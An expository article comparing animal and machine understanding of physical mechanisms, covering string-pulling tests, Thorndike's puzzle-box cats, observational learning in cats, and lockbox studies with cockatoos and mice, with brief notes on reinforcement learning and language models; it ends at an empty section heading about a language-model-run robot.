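# Animal tool use and the understanding of physical mechanisms, compared with machine learning systems

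## Using a mechanism and understanding it

The study of physical understanding in animals concerns the difference between making a thing work and knowing why it works. *What's inside your cat's head?*, a review of research on cats (Vitale Shreve and Udell, 2015), describes an experiment in which domestic cats learned to pull a string to bring food within reach. When a second string with nothing on the end was placed beside the first, the cats chose between the two at random. The test gave no evidence that they understood which string would bring the food.

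Psychologists have given animals this kind of problem for about a century. More than 200 studies have tested string pulling alone, in more than 160 species of birds and mammals (Jacobs and Osvath, 2015, *The string-pulling paradigm in comparative psychology*). More recently, researchers have given similar tests to machine learning systems, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data or practice instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In both animals and machines, very different processes can produce the same correct act, so the act alone does not show which process produced it.

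### Basic terms

A physical mechanism is an arrangement of parts, such as levers, strings or supports, in which moving one part moves another. For example, pulling the cord on a window blind moves the blind.

The standard definition of tool use, quoted in *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, is stricter than the everyday one. An animal must hold and directly manipulate an object from its surroundings to change the form, position or condition of something else, and it must itself orient the object effectively. The definition does not require the animal to understand anything. McCormack, Hoerl and Butterfill, in *Tool Use and Causal Cognition*, give the example of a person who has no screwdriver and uses a coin as a tool to loosen a screw. A cat that pulls a string to get food is arguably not using a tool, because the experimenter tied the string to the food and laid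 it out. Psychologists treat string-pulling and tool use together anyway, because both leave open what the animal knows about the connection between the object it holds and what it wants.

An association is a learned link between a situation, an act and its result that carries no information about why the act works. Someone who opens the curtains every morning with a gadget, without knowing how it works, is relying on an association. Trial-and-error learning builds such links through practice, as acts that happen to succeed become more frequent. A tenant with a stiff front door tries jiggling the key in a dozen ways, and after a few weeks goes straight to the one that turns the lock. Psychologists call this tendency to repeat successful acts the law of effect, a term from Edward Thorndike, who studied cats in puzzle boxes.

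One-shot inference is choosing the right action on the first attempt, or after one observation, by working out what that action will do. A first success is much weaker evidence of inference when nobody knows the learner's history. For example, an adult who fetches a broom handle to sweep a ball out from under the sofa looks like they are using inference, but they have had decades of practice moving things with sticks.

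Means-end understanding is knowing that acting on one object is a way to obtain another, as when a diner tugs the tablecloth to bring the salt closer. Causal understanding is the further knowledge of what makes an act work. It shows in correct behaviour when appearances change but the mechanism does not, or the reverse. If someone replaces a window blind's cord with a green shoelace, a person who understands the blind will pull the shoelace. If someone instead cuts the cord near the top, the part within reach looks the same, but a person who understands the blind and saw the cut will not pull it.

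Even in people, the ability to use a tool can be separate from an understanding of how it works. Goldenberg, in the volume that McCormack and colleagues introduce, distinguishes manipulation knowledge (the stored routine for a familiar tool) from mechanical reasoning (working out how an unfamiliar one could be used). Some of the neurological patients he describes can still handle familiar objects to some extent but cannot see what a new tool might be good for. Others have more trouble with the routines, while their reasoning may survive. The most severely impaired patients press a knife into a loaf without moving it back and forth. An observer therefore cannot tell which ability someone is using just by watching them slice bread competently, and there is no reason to expect to learn more by watching a cat operate a mechanism.

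### What a cat might know about a string

The most modest of three accounts of the cat's knowledge is that it knows only that food follows pulling. The cat pulls because pulling has brought food here before, and this knowledge gives it no reason to prefer one string to another.

A cat might instead know that a visible pattern predicts food. It may have learned that pulling a string that touches food brings the food closer. Or it may follow the proximity rule and choose the string whose near end is closest to the food, whether or not the two are attached. Either rule often leads to the right choice, so an experimenter can't tell from a correct choice alone whether the cat understands how the string works.

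The most demanding account is that the cat knows that pulling one object moves another if the two are physically attached. Psychologists call this attachment connectivity. An animal that understands connectivity would treat a ribbon or a chain like a string, and would ignore a string that merely lies against the food.

A test with one baited string cannot distinguish between these accounts, because they all predict that the animal will pull it. The animal may not even need everything that any one of them describes. Each tug brings the food visibly closer, and this perceptual feedback can reinforce pulling, so an animal that began by pawing idly at the string can get the food without a plan.

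Experimenters therefore add strings. In the patterned-string task several strings lie within reach and only one has food at its far end, and the arrangement gets harder as the strings slant or cross. The usual assumption, as Albiach-Serrano, Call and Bugnyar (2012) put it, is that a subject that perceives the means-end connections will pull the baited string. That may well be true, but the converse does not follow. A subject that pulls the baited string may only have noticed what touches what. The accounts predict different choices across a series of arrangements:

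| Arrangement | Pulling is followed by food | Proximity rule | Touching predicts food | A pull travels through an attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One baited string | Pulls | Pulls | Pulls | Pulls |
| Two parallel strings, one baited | Chance | Baited string | Baited string | Baited string |
| Two crossed strings, one baited | Chance | Wrong string | Baited string | Baited string |
| Food touching both strings, tied to one | Chance | Chance | Chance | Tied string |

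The bottom row is a transfer test, which changes a learned task so that a rule about appearances and a rule about the mechanism give different answers. The first few trials matter most, because an animal that gets fifty attempts can learn "choose the one with the knot" as a new visible pattern and end up in the right-hand column through practice.

Cats choose randomly between two parallel strings, which puts them in the left-hand column, though that placement is less certain than it looks in the table. Vitale Shreve and Udell note that the experimenters suspected cats may find string-pulling rewarding in itself, and a cat that is enjoying the string has no reason to choose the baited one. Random choices could reflect ignorance, boredom or play. A consistent wrong choice is far more informative because it points to a particular rule. Taylor and colleagues have therefore argued for what they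 call signature testing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* discusses. The experimenter looks for the whole pattern of errors, limits and biases that a given process would produce, as well as whether the animal got the food.

Researchers also disagree about which explanation to prefer when two fit the same result. Many treat association as the default because they consider it simpler or more widespread among animals. Critics reply that simpler explanations are not generally truer, and that someone can construct an associative explanation for any result after the fact. The second objection seems more serious, and the remedy is to write down the predictions before seeing the results.

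### Causes that cannot be seen

An animal that passed the test in every row of the table might still not understand strings. The psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli doubt that any animal other than a human fully understands physical causes. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that humans and other animals both learn about relations they can perceive, such as contact between a stick and a nut, but only humans reinterpret those relations in terms of causes that can't be perceived, such as force or gravity. A person sees that a taut string, a rigid stick and a shove with the hand all transmit force, and applies what they learn about one to the others, although they look nothing alike. On this view, other animals learn each case more or less separately.

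Penn and colleagues reject outright the claim that animals merely associate, and find ample evidence against traditional associationist models. An earlier review by Penn and Povinelli (2007), *Causal cognition in human and nonhuman animals*, likewise found that the results fit neither the associationist account nor the view that animals reason much as people do. But Penn and colleagues see no compelling evidence that other animals form even tacit theories of hidden mechanisms, reason back from an effect to an unobserved cause, or look for an explanation when something goes wrong. They add that several kinds of experiment, above all tasks in which an animal must steer food past a trap, provide positive evidence that other animals lack this ability.

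In one study that involved no food, an experimenter secretly weighted a wooden block off-centre so that it would not stand up. Three-year-old children explored the block in various ways to find out what was wrong with it, while chimpanzees simply kept trying to stand it up. McCormack and colleagues report this as part of Povinelli and Penn's case that other primates care whether an act succeeds but never consider why. New Caledonian crows make their own tools in the wild, yet *Folks physics for crows?* (Taylor, 2020) finds growing evidence that they do not reason about unobservable causal mechanisms either.

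Seed and colleagues dispute this. In their experiments, some primates and some birds of the crow family treated a functionally relevant property, such as weight or length, differently from an arbitrary one, such as colour, and they take this as a sign of what they call structural knowledge. Povinelli and Penn accept that animals can do this but do not consider it very significant. McCormack and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the term "abstract concept". Seed's side holds that representing weight at all means going beyond what the senses provide, while the other side holds that an animal can represent weight in a way that stays close to perception. Another experiment will not settle that part of the dispute, though it might settle the part about explanations.

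The philosopher Christopher Peacocke is stricter still, arguing that even inventive tool use doesn't prove that an animal understands causes. An animal could follow rules such as "when the stick is rigid, push with it; when it is floppy, drag with it" and combine them in new ways without any understanding of causes. He would find surprise at discovering an unexpected mechanism more convincing, because an animal that had only rules linking goals to actions would have no expectation about the mechanism and so no reason to be surprised.

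Other researchers think the yes-or-no question is a poor one. Woodward (2011), in *A Philosopher Looks at Tool Use and Causal Understanding*, relates tool use to rival philosophical theories of causation and describes causal understanding as having several dimensions. One kind of causal knowledge is about which changes produce which other changes. Another is geometrical and mechanical, and is about the physical process that connects cause to effect. The person with the curtain gadget has plenty of the first kind and none of the second. Somebody who can see how the wheels of a clock mesh, but not which knob sets the hands, is in the opposite position. Adult humans usually combine the two, but Woodward sees no reason why every species must. An infant or a monkey might therefore look longer at a physically odd event and still fail to use the same fact when reaching for something. Causal knowledge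 can also vary in how far it separates a means from its end, and in its source, since some creatures may learn causes from their own actions but not by watching.

Starzak and Gray (2021) have turned this into a programme for comparing species. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them, animals can differ in the kinds of causal information they pick up, the sources they draw on, how they process and integrate it, and how flexibly they act on it. Whether a cat understands strings then becomes several smaller questions, which may have different answers. For example, a cat might learn readily from pulling a string itself but learn nothing from watching another cat pull one.

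The two positions predict different results. If Penn and Povinelli are right, every nonhuman species should fail when the familiar visible cues are gone and only the hidden cause carries over. If the graded view is right, different species should fail on different tests. The graded view is more useful for designing experiments, but almost any mixture of passes and failures will fit it until researchers define a scale for each dimension. Penn and Povinelli's position is easier to refute, which is a strength. Its weakness is the human standard it assumes, because people routinely operate locks, taps and curtains without thinking about unobservable forces.

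### Learning machines

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program acts, receives rewards and changes its behaviour to obtain more of them. Its inventors drew on research into animal learning, and it now informs that research in turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one method, the temporal-difference model, accounts for a wide range of results on conditioning in animals. A program that learned to pull a string this way would be in much the same position as the cat, because it might have learned about the attachment or only that pulling brings a reward.

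Language models are AI systems trained mainly to predict text. Their training text includes a great deal about knots, levers and pulleys, so a model can often identify which string to pull even though it has never pulled one. A correct first answer from a model is harder to interpret than an animal's, because the model may have worked the problem out or its training text may have included a nearly identical one.

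A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, often given a chosen action. A program with one can predict the results of several pulls and carry out only the best, which is a reasonable machine counterpart of one-shot inference. Cognitive scientists had earlier built something similar by hand to explain human judgement. Battaglia and colleagues' "intuitive physics engine" runs rough simulations of objects to guess, for instance, whether a tower of blocks will fall, and it reproduces people's illusions and biases as well as their correct answers. Good prediction doesn't settle whether a system understands the mechanism, since a world model could consist of visible patterns learned in very fine detail.

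Cats became a point of comparison for AI partly because Thorndike drew the law of effect, a precursor of reinforcement learning, from his experiments with them. The other reason is that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has more recently argued that AI systems know less about the physical world than a house cat does.

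## Cats in puzzle boxes: learning curves

Thorndike turned to experiments because he distrusted stories about clever pets. The naturalist George Romanes had gathered about half a dozen reports of cats that opened latched doors by springing at the handle and pressing the thumb piece, and concluded that such cats have a definite idea of how a door works. In *Animal Intelligence* (1898), Thorndike complained that people report only the successes, such as a dog that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, and not the hundreds of times dogs get lost.

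Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes and timed their escapes. He was 23 at the time and had studied psychology for two years, according to *Comparative Psychology and the Objectification of Mind* (Clark, 2019).

### Twelve cats and fifteen boxes

A typical box was 20 inches long, 15 wide and 12 high, with bars that let the cat see food outside. In most of the boxes, a weight pulled the door open as soon as the cat released a bolt. In box A, the cat had to pull a wire loop that hung six inches above the floor, and a string ran from the loop over a pulley to the bolt. In box C, it had to turn a wooden button, a short bar that pivoted on a nail above the door. Box I had a lever that the cat had to press down two inches. Thorndike kept the loops and levers away from the widest gaps between the bars, because cats attack large openings first and might have hit a nearby loop by luck.

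Thorndike used twelve cats, all but one of them under a year old, and kept them in what he called "practically utter hunger". The hunger mattered, since a well-fed cat might stay in the box for lack of a reason to leave. None of the cats had encountered any of the mechanisms before, so Thorndike knew their relevant history. Owners who tell stories about their pets usually lack this information.

Most of the cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything within reach for eight or ten minutes and paid little attention to the food. Eventually a paw caught the loop. Cat 12 took 160 seconds to get out of box A the first time. Its next five escapes took 30, 90, 60, 15 and 28 seconds, and by the end of 24 trials it was getting out in six or seven seconds. Every cat that tried boxes A, C, D, E and I learned to escape from them.

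Box G was harder. It had a thumb latch like the ones in Romanes's stories, and the latch fell back into place unless the cat also pushed the door outwards. All eight cats that tried it pressed the thumb piece at some point while struggling, but only five got out, and only three learned to do it reliably. Cat 6 escaped on eleven of its first twelve trials, in times that ranged from under two minutes to almost eighteen, and then failed three times in a row. Cat 1 escaped six times in nine trials, once in only 50 seconds, and then failed four times in a row, even though Thorndike left it in the box for an hour the last time.

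Thorndike thought these results explained away Romanes's reports about cats. If three cats in eight can learn to open a thumb latch by accident, three in a thousand may well do the same at a stable door, and people write about those three.

### The argument from the slope

Thorndike argued that the cats' escape times rule out reasoning. If a cat worked out what the loop does, it should from then on pull the loop as soon as it is put in the box, so a graph of its escape times should drop vertically and stay down. He plotted such graphs, now known as learning curves, for many cats. Among scores of cases, he found no sudden drop in any box that required a complicated act. He concluded that the gradual slope represents "the wearing smooth of a path in the brain" and not a decision.

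Thorndike allowed that the curve can also drop suddenly without any inference. When the act is simple and the cat happens to be attending to it, one success can fix the association completely. Boxes E and I came close to this. In box E the cat only had to reach out between the bars and claw at a string, which is roughly what a trapped cat does anyway.

The failures of cats 1 and 6 are better evidence than the slope of the learning curves that the cats did not understand the latch. A cat that had understood it on its sixth escape should not be unable to get out a few trials later. But a cat could know what the latch does and lack the coordination to press and push together, and Thorndike attributed the failures partly to weariness.

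Box Z had no mechanism for the cat to operate. Thorndike opened it himself whenever the cat licked itself or, for three of the seven cats, scratched itself. All seven learned to do it. Neither action has a physical connection with the door, so the cats could only have learned an association. If cats can learn a link like this, then learning to pull a loop doesn't show that they understand how the loop opens the door.

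Over time, the cats in box Z reduced the lick to a quick turn of the head with a flick or two of the tongue. If Thorndike then kept the door shut, the cat did not immediately lick again, whereas a cat that pressed a thumb piece without result would press it again straight away. Thorndike admitted that he did not know why. A cat with some grasp of mechanisms might well behave like this, but so might a cat that is simply more drawn to a rattling latch than to licking its clean fur.

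### The law of effect as an algorithm

Thorndike explained the slope by the law of effect, the tendency to repeat successful acts. *Thorndike's Law 2.0* quotes a version in which greater satisfaction strengthens the tendency more. The law is precise enough to turn into a small algorithm.

Take an imaginary cat with ten possible acts, of which only pulling the loop opens the door. Each act starts with a weight of 1. The cat draws an act at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and keeps drawing until the door opens. The successful act then gains 1. After *s* escapes the loop pull has a weight of 1 + *s* and all ten acts together have a weight of 10 + *s*, so the next escape takes on average

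(10 + *s*) / (1 + *s*) = 1 + 9 / (1 + *s*) attempts.

That comes to an average of 10 attempts for the first escape, 5.5 for the second, then 4, 3.25 and 2.8, falling to about 1.4 by the 24th. The imaginary cat never decides anything, yet its curve has the same general shape as cat 12's.

The rule also produces jagged curves like the real ones. Because each attempt is a random draw, the second escape takes more attempts than the first about 31 per cent of the time, even though the cat has already learned something. Thorndike noticed the same jaggedness in his records and explained it the same way, saying that the first few successes are largely accidents and so come at irregular intervals. He also thought that lack of pleasure actively stamps out the useless acts. The rule is simpler in this respect, because those acts keep their weight of 1 and only their share of the total shrinks.

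A learner that infers the mechanism from its first escape goes from 10 attempts to 1 and stays there. That looks like a clear difference, but it depends on a number that the example simply assumed. If each success adds 90 to the weight instead of 1, the same blind rule produces a sudden drop:

| Escape | Each success adds 1 | Each success adds 90 | Infers the mechanism at the first escape |
|---|---|---|---|
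| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.02 | 1 |

An observer who only timed the escapes could not tell the learner that adds 90 from the learner that understands the loop. This is a numerical version of Thorndike's own exception. A programmer can look up how much weight a success adds, but a psychologist has to estimate it for a cat from the curve, and so can't use the same curve to show that the cat did more than add weight. A transfer test could distinguish the two learners, for example by cutting the string in full view of the cat and leaving the loop in place.

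The rule is also a very small example of reinforcement learning. Many later methods instead compare the reward with the reward the learner expected and adjust the behaviour by the difference, which researchers call the prediction error. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes this idea as long central to the field. Under such a method, an escape that the cat fully expects teaches it almost nothing, whereas the rule above keeps adding 1.

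The example also skips a problem that real learners face, which is working out which act produced the food. A cat may bite a bar, rub against the wall and then pull the loop, and the food follows all three acts within seconds. The imaginary cat credits only the loop pull because the example was written that way. *Finding minimal action sequences with a simple evaluation of actions* treats the puzzle box as this kind of problem. The cat can perform any number of irrelevant acts and still get the food, but with practice it drops most of them. A learning rule that favours short sequences would have this effect even if the cat gained no insight into the latch.

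### Hidden workings and smooth averages

*The irreconcilability of insight* recounts how Wolfgang Köhler, the psychologist whose work with chimpanzees made "insight" a technical term, answered Thorndike at length. Köhler objected, among other things, that the boxes hid their workings. An animal that cannot see what a loop is attached to cannot infer what the loop does, and an intelligent person in the same position would also have to start by fumbling.

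The objection is fair for some of the boxes but much less so for others. In the boxes with loops, much of the action took place at a bolt and a weight that the cat had no reason to connect with the loop. In box C, the mechanism was a piece of wood that blocked the door until the cat turned it, and there was very little else to see. The cats still found the solution by scrabbling. They learned it less easily than the loop in box A, which Thorndike attributed to attention, because a cat usually turned the wood by accident while trying to do something else and so did not notice which part of its movement had worked.

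Thorndike had built two boxes that could have tested the objection directly. In box B, the string ran from the bolt across the top of the box, where the cat could see it, and ended in a loop at the back. In box B1, the loop was in the same place, but the string ran outside the box and came in through a hole, so the cat could neither see nor touch it. A cat that uses what it sees should learn to escape from B faster than from B1.

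In box B, the cat could see the string, but it could also open the door by pulling the string anywhere along the top, so it had more ways to succeed by luck. Thorndike also didn't compare B with B1. His table of the boxes that each cat learned includes B for one cat and B1 for none. A fair comparison would run the string behind glass in one box and behind wood in the other, with the loop as the only thing to pull in both.

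Donald Adams repeated Thorndike's experiments in 1929 and found the cats' behaviour less random than Thorndike had described. A cat that tries sensible things first is not choosing from ten equally likely acts. This does not show that the cat understands the box, since previous experience of doors, cupboards and curtains would also narrow down what it tries.

Averaging across cats can also make sudden learning look gradual, so the slope of a group's curve doesn't reliably show how each cat learned. Suppose ten cats each need 10 attempts per escape until they suddenly work out the loop, and only 1 from then on. If one more cat works it out after each trial, the group's average falls in a straight line from 10 to 9.1, 8.2, 7.3 and so on, even though each cat learned in a single step. Thorndike mostly plotted his cats individually, so this problem does not undermine his argument, but it does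 undermine any version that relies on a group average.

A smooth curve from a single cat can also hide sudden learning. Lewis (2021), in *Learning Movements by Association without Reinforcement*, describes how the psychologist W. K. Estes divided a situation into many small elements, each of which becomes linked to an act all at once or not at all. Suppose the inside of a box has 100 noticeable details, and each escape links a random 20 of them to pulling the loop. The cat improves gradually even though each link forms all at once, because 20 details prompt it to pull after one escape, 36 after two, and about 49 after three.

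### Cats that rub against poles

Estes was developing the ideas of Edwin Guthrie, who rejected the law of effect. Guthrie held that an animal needs only a single trial to link a situation to whatever it does there, and that reward does not strengthen the link. In his view, escape matters only because it takes the cat out of the box before it can do something else and overwrite what it has just learned.

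Guthrie and George Horton built a glass-fronted puzzle box that opened when a cat pushed a pole, and in 1946 they published an account of how the cats got out. They filmed the cats and drew each one at the moment it moved the pole. They had little interest in escape times and did not report them. Lewis reports that a given cat often struck nearly the same pose at each escape, but that the poses varied widely between cats. One might back into the pole every time and another might rub it with a flank. Guthrie and Horton took the repetition as proof that a cat simply repeats what it did last time.

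Lewis tested the theory by simulation. His model cat lives on a grid of 20 by 20 squares and escapes when it reaches a particular square. When it returns to a square, it repeats the move it made there before, except that 5 per cent of the time it moves at random. Without some randomness, it walks in circles for ever. It receives no reward. Across 50 cats, the median first escape took about 19,000 moves, and the median for later escapes was between 125 and 435. A second version could also cut out backtracking and rearrange corners, and by its eleventh escape the median cat was taking the shortest possible route of 34 moves.

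A falling learning curve is therefore not good evidence for the law of effect, and it certainly doesn't settle what a cat understands. The simulation gave less support to Guthrie's explanation of the poses. He expected the last movements before an escape to be the most stable, but in Lewis's first model they were slightly less stable than earlier ones. Guthrie's reasoning also has a flaw, because the experimenter keeps putting the cat back in the box, where new movements can replace the last ones just as they can replace earlier ones.

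In 1979 Moore and Stuttard offered a much simpler explanation for the poses. Cats greet people by rubbing against them, and a cat that cannot reach the person rubs against something nearby. Guthrie and Horton had been sitting in full view of their cats. Moore and Stuttard put cats in a similar box with a pole that did nothing, and the cats rubbed it only when they could see a person. The rubbing looked the same every time because it is a fixed greeting that cats do not have to learn.

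Imada, Tsukahara and Imada (1987), in *An Experimental Study of Rod-Touching Behavior in Cats*, came to the same conclusion from rather mixed results. One of their four cats often rubbed a rod when an observer was present and stopped when she left. A second cat played with the rod using its paws but did most of its rubbing on the front wall, and the other two sat motionless in a back corner. In a follow-up, the first two cats tended to move around the cage to stay close to the observer. Only one cat rubbed the rod as a greeting, which is thin support for a claim about cats in general, but its behavior does show that rubbing can be unrelated to escape.

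*Cats in a Puzzle Box (1946)*, a review of Guthrie and Horton's film on the website Cinema Cats, notes that the first cat rubs the pole competently by its fifteenth trial. The reviewer finds it hard to tell whether the cat knows that rubbing the pole opens the door.

Thorndike believed that his method freed the animals from the observer's influence, but somebody had to watch the cats to time them. Cats often greet people by rubbing against things, and a cat could open box A by rubbing against the loop in the right way, so a few of the escapes may have been greetings. Greeting can't explain many more of them, because most of the cats were clawing and biting, and no greeting behavior described so far would open a thumb latch.

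### Cats that watched other cats

The cats described so far all learned from their own movements. If a cat could learn the solution by watching, it would not need a long run of accidental successes, and both the law of effect and Guthrie's theory would be incomplete. Thorndike found that a cat that had failed to discover the loop for itself did not learn to use it by watching another cat. A cat that had failed with the thumb latch also did not learn when he took its paw and pressed the latch with it.

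Later experimenters had more success in getting cats to learn by watching. *Cats Did Not Change Their Problem-Solving Behaviours after Human Demonstrations* (Arahori, Kimura and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 1944 study in which Herbert and Harsh let cats watch trained cats solve five problems. When the task was fairly easy and suited to a cat, such as moving a cart or pulling a string, the cats that had watched solved it faster. Herbert and Harsh concluded that natural situations give cats a better chance, which may partly explain why Thorndike's observer cats learned nothing.

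E. Roy John and colleagues reported the most striking results in 1968. In their first experiment, a buzzer warned cats to jump a low hurdle to avoid an electric shock. Six cats learned by practice, while six others watched them and then watched an expert. When their turn came, five of the six observers learned faster than the cats they had been paired with, and two needed only one or two shocks before they jumped reliably. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of watching, because each observer also had one practice trial a day, with a shock if it failed to jump. Three observers made their first correct jump during one of these trials.

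In the second experiment, six cats shared a cage with a trained cat that pressed a lever for food whenever a light flickered. By the third day, four of the six pressed correctly on at least 90 per cent of trials. One of them scored 100 per cent on its first day after watching three presses, and another reached 100 per cent on the second day after watching sixteen. Six cats that the experimenters trained by hand learned more slowly, and two of them never pressed the lever in six days. The cats that had watched also made fewer unnecessary presses when the light was off, averaging 28 on the last day compared with 89 for the hand-trained cats.

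The cat that scored 100 per cent on its first day has exactly the learning curve that Thorndike said he never saw. John's team took results like this as evidence that cats can learn without being rewarded and without performing the act. But watching may only have drawn the cat's attention to the lever, without teaching it how to press. Psychologists call this local enhancement, in which one animal's activity draws another's attention to a place or an object. A cat that attends to the lever will paw at it, and getting food for this will teach it to keep pressing.

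As a control, John's team had six more cats watch a companion walk to the food dish when the light flickered, and none of the six ever pressed the lever. This rules out the idea that company alone, or time in the cage, makes cats press levers, but it leaves local enhancement possible, since these cats never saw another cat take an interest in the lever. They also got food for going to the dish, so they had little reason to explore. A better control would have been a companion that sat by the lever and sniffed it, or a lever that moved by itself. Even a cat that copied the press exactly would not have needed to know what the lever did inside the wall.

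Arahori and colleagues tested whether cats could learn from people instead. Thirty cats had to scratch at a tray to slide it out of a transparent drawer with food inside, and half of them first watched a woman do it with her fingers. Another 40 had to get food out of a transparent tube open at both ends, and half of them also saw demonstrations. A further experiment used an opaque tube. The demonstrations made no detectable difference in any of the three experiments. These cats were not hungry, and most lived in cat cafés, where they regularly see strangers using their hands. The observer cats in John's lever-pressing study had gone without food for 24 hours and watched a cat they lived with, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

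## Boxes with several locks: cockatoos and a robot run by a language model

In most of Thorndike's boxes, a single act opened the door, so a cat that hit the loop by chance got out at once. A lockbox is a puzzle with several moving parts, such as bars, wheels and bolts, some of which move only when others are in the right position. The animal reaches the food only after opening the last lock, so its earlier correct acts go unrewarded.

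This is hard to explain by the law of effect. Auersperg, Kacelnik and von Bayern (2013) point out in *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem* that reinforcement easily builds a long sequence if a trainer rewards each step, or starts with the step nearest the food and adds earlier ones, but not if the animal meets the whole sequence at once. They suggest that an animal could still learn the sequence if it finds progress towards the food rewarding in itself.

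### How many attempts a lockbox should take

In a simple example, a bolt holds the door of a box shut and a pin holds the bolt in place. The pin slides freely in and out, the bolt slides only when the pin is out, and the door opens only when the bolt is drawn. Someone who can see and understands this can open the box in three moves.

A learner that picks one of the three parts at random each time needs 16 attempts on average, because it keeps trying stuck parts and pushing the pin and bolt back in. If the pin and bolt stay off once removed, the average drops to 9, or three for each part.

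A learner can do much better than this without seeing how the parts connect. It only has to infer that a stuck part will stay stuck until something else moves, and to leave alone whatever it has already opened. On average, it finds the pin in 2 attempts and the bolt in another 1.5, then opens the door, for a total of 4.5 attempts and never more than 6. The next time, it needs only 3. With five locks that come off in a fixed order, the learner that keeps track averages 10 attempts, compared with 25 for the blind learner.

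### Five locks and a cashew

Auersperg and colleagues gave ten Goffin's cockatoos, which are small parrots, a wooden box with a piece of cashew behind a clear window. A bar held the window shut, a wheel blocked the bar, a bolt stopped the wheel from turning, a screw held the bolt down, and a pin ran through the end of the screw. Each lock needed a different movement, and the pin had to come out first. The birds had practised only with the bar.

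One bird, Pipin, opened all five locks without help in his fifth session, after less than 100 minutes with the box. Five others opened all five after the experimenters added locks one at a time, let them watch a skilled bird, or did both. Birds later failed at a lock they had already opened in only 7 of 32 cases, and the time they spent on a lock fell abruptly after the first success. As with the puzzle boxes, a sudden drop does not by itself show inference.

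The transfer tests are more informative. Auersperg and colleagues gave the six successful birds altered boxes and recorded which lock each bird touched first. If the wheel is missing, for example, nothing holds the bar, and a bird that understands this should ignore the pin, screw and bolt. Each bird met each altered arrangement only four times, so it had little chance to relearn.

| Test | Right lock first, above chance | No better than chance |
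|---|---|---|
| Usual order, one lock or none missing | Pin, screw, bolt or wheel missing | All five present |
| New order, one lock or none missing | All five present; pin missing; screw missing | Bolt missing; wheel missing |
| Two locks missing | Wheel and screw missing | Pin and bolt missing |
| Middle cut out of one lock | Wheel cut | Screw cut |

A bird that repeated a memorised routine from pin to bar would have failed whenever a lock was missing from the usual order, but the birds succeeded with all four of those arrangements. Oddly, they were less reliable with the familiar box, which had all five locks in place. They touched the pin first in 37.5 per cent of those trials, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance, and with so few birds that difference could be luck.

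The last two tests look like weaker evidence. In both arrangements the birds passed, the right answer was the bar, the lock closest to the food and the one they had practised first. A bird that likes to try the bar would pass those two arrangements and fail the other two. With the screw cut, the birds went to the bar when they should have gone to the bolt, and Auersperg and colleagues suspect this was left over from the early practice. But a liking for the bar can't explain the results of the first test, where the right answer was a different lock each time.

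Three birds also found a shortcut that the experimenters had not planned. They began shifting some locks just far enough to free the next one, instead of removing them completely. This suggests they had learned something about which locks blocked which, although a bird could also find the shortcut by testing the next lock after every nudge.

### Three birds and an unfamiliar wheel

In *Mechanical Problem Solving in Goffin's Cockatoos*, Baum, Rössler and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the learning. They trained three adult cockatoos to slide the bar and open the door within a minute, and then added the wheel. The birds now had to turn the wheel until its slot lined up with a crosspiece, then pull the wheel off before the bar would move. The wheel was in plain view, so Köhler's complaint that Thorndike's boxes hid their workings applies much less here.

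At first the birds mostly treated the box as if the wheel weren't there. They explored it only after their old method had failed. Baum and colleagues think this makes strong reasoning about moving parts an unlikely explanation, since a bird capable of it could have seen at once that the wheel was in the way. A bird might also just try what worked last time because trying is cheap. That would excuse the first few pushes at the bar, but the birds took far longer than that, as the figures in Baum and colleagues' preprint show:

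| Bird | First solution | Last solution |
|---|---|---|
| Fini | 33 minutes, 208 contacts | 28 seconds, 13 contacts |
| Muki | 100 minutes, 462 contacts | 89 seconds, 30 contacts |
| Zozo | 52 minutes, 570 contacts | 12 seconds, 5 contacts |

Blind choice among three parts should take about nine attempts if every attempt on a free part works. Hundreds of contacts mean that the birds kept returning to the wrong parts, or that they touched the wheel without managing to remove it. Baum and colleagues separate these possibilities by writing the solution time as a product:

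time = (all contacts ÷ useful contacts) × useful contacts × (time ÷ all contacts)

A contact is useful if the bird touches the part that needs to move next. The first factor measures how well the bird chooses where to act, the second how skilled it is with each lock, and the third how quickly it works. All three improved, but Muki's gain came mainly from skill, whereas Fini's came from better choices and a faster pace. Two birds whose times fall in the same way may therefore have learned different things.

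The steepest drop came between the first and second solutions. Baum and colleagues think this is too fast for reinforcement learning that adjusts in small steps, and that memory of single episodes fits better. That argument counts only against slow learning rules. The birds' choices kept improving gradually for many sessions, and the birds had lapses. Muki once removed the wheel and then failed for 12 minutes to slide the bar, which he had mastered in training.

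### Mice that got better with their paws

Mice show a similar split between choosing a mechanism and handling it. In *Mouse lockbox*, Boon, Andresen and colleagues (2025) gave 12 mice a box with a lever, a stick, a ball and a sliding door, which had to be moved in that order. The mice had unlimited ordinary food and worked for a hidden oat flake, according to *Mouse Lockbox Dataset* (Reiske, Boon and colleagues, 2025). Three of the 12 solved the box at first exposure. After 11 trials with each mechanism on its own, nine of the 12 solved the full box on their next try.

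Boon and colleagues then compared two models of how the mice chose. One assumed that the mice picked mechanisms at random, weighted by each mouse's general preferences. The other assumed that they usually picked the mechanism that would move next. The random model fitted whole trials better. The second model's relative fit improved only in later trials, and only for the ball and the door, the last two steps. In simulations, better handling accounted for most of the mice's improvement, but the simulated mice fully matched the real ones only when they also chose better near the end.

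An earlier preprint, *Mechanical problem solving in mice*, had credited the improvement mainly to habituation (the mice getting used to the box) and had found no smart strategy. The same kind of data has thus supported two different explanations in about a year. Habituation alone doesn't explain well the results of *Lockbox enrichment facilitates manipulative and cognitive activities for mice*, in which all the mice with two months of lockbox practice solved a new two-step box. They did better than the other groups but spent no more time interacting with the box.

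### A language model chooses, a robot pulls

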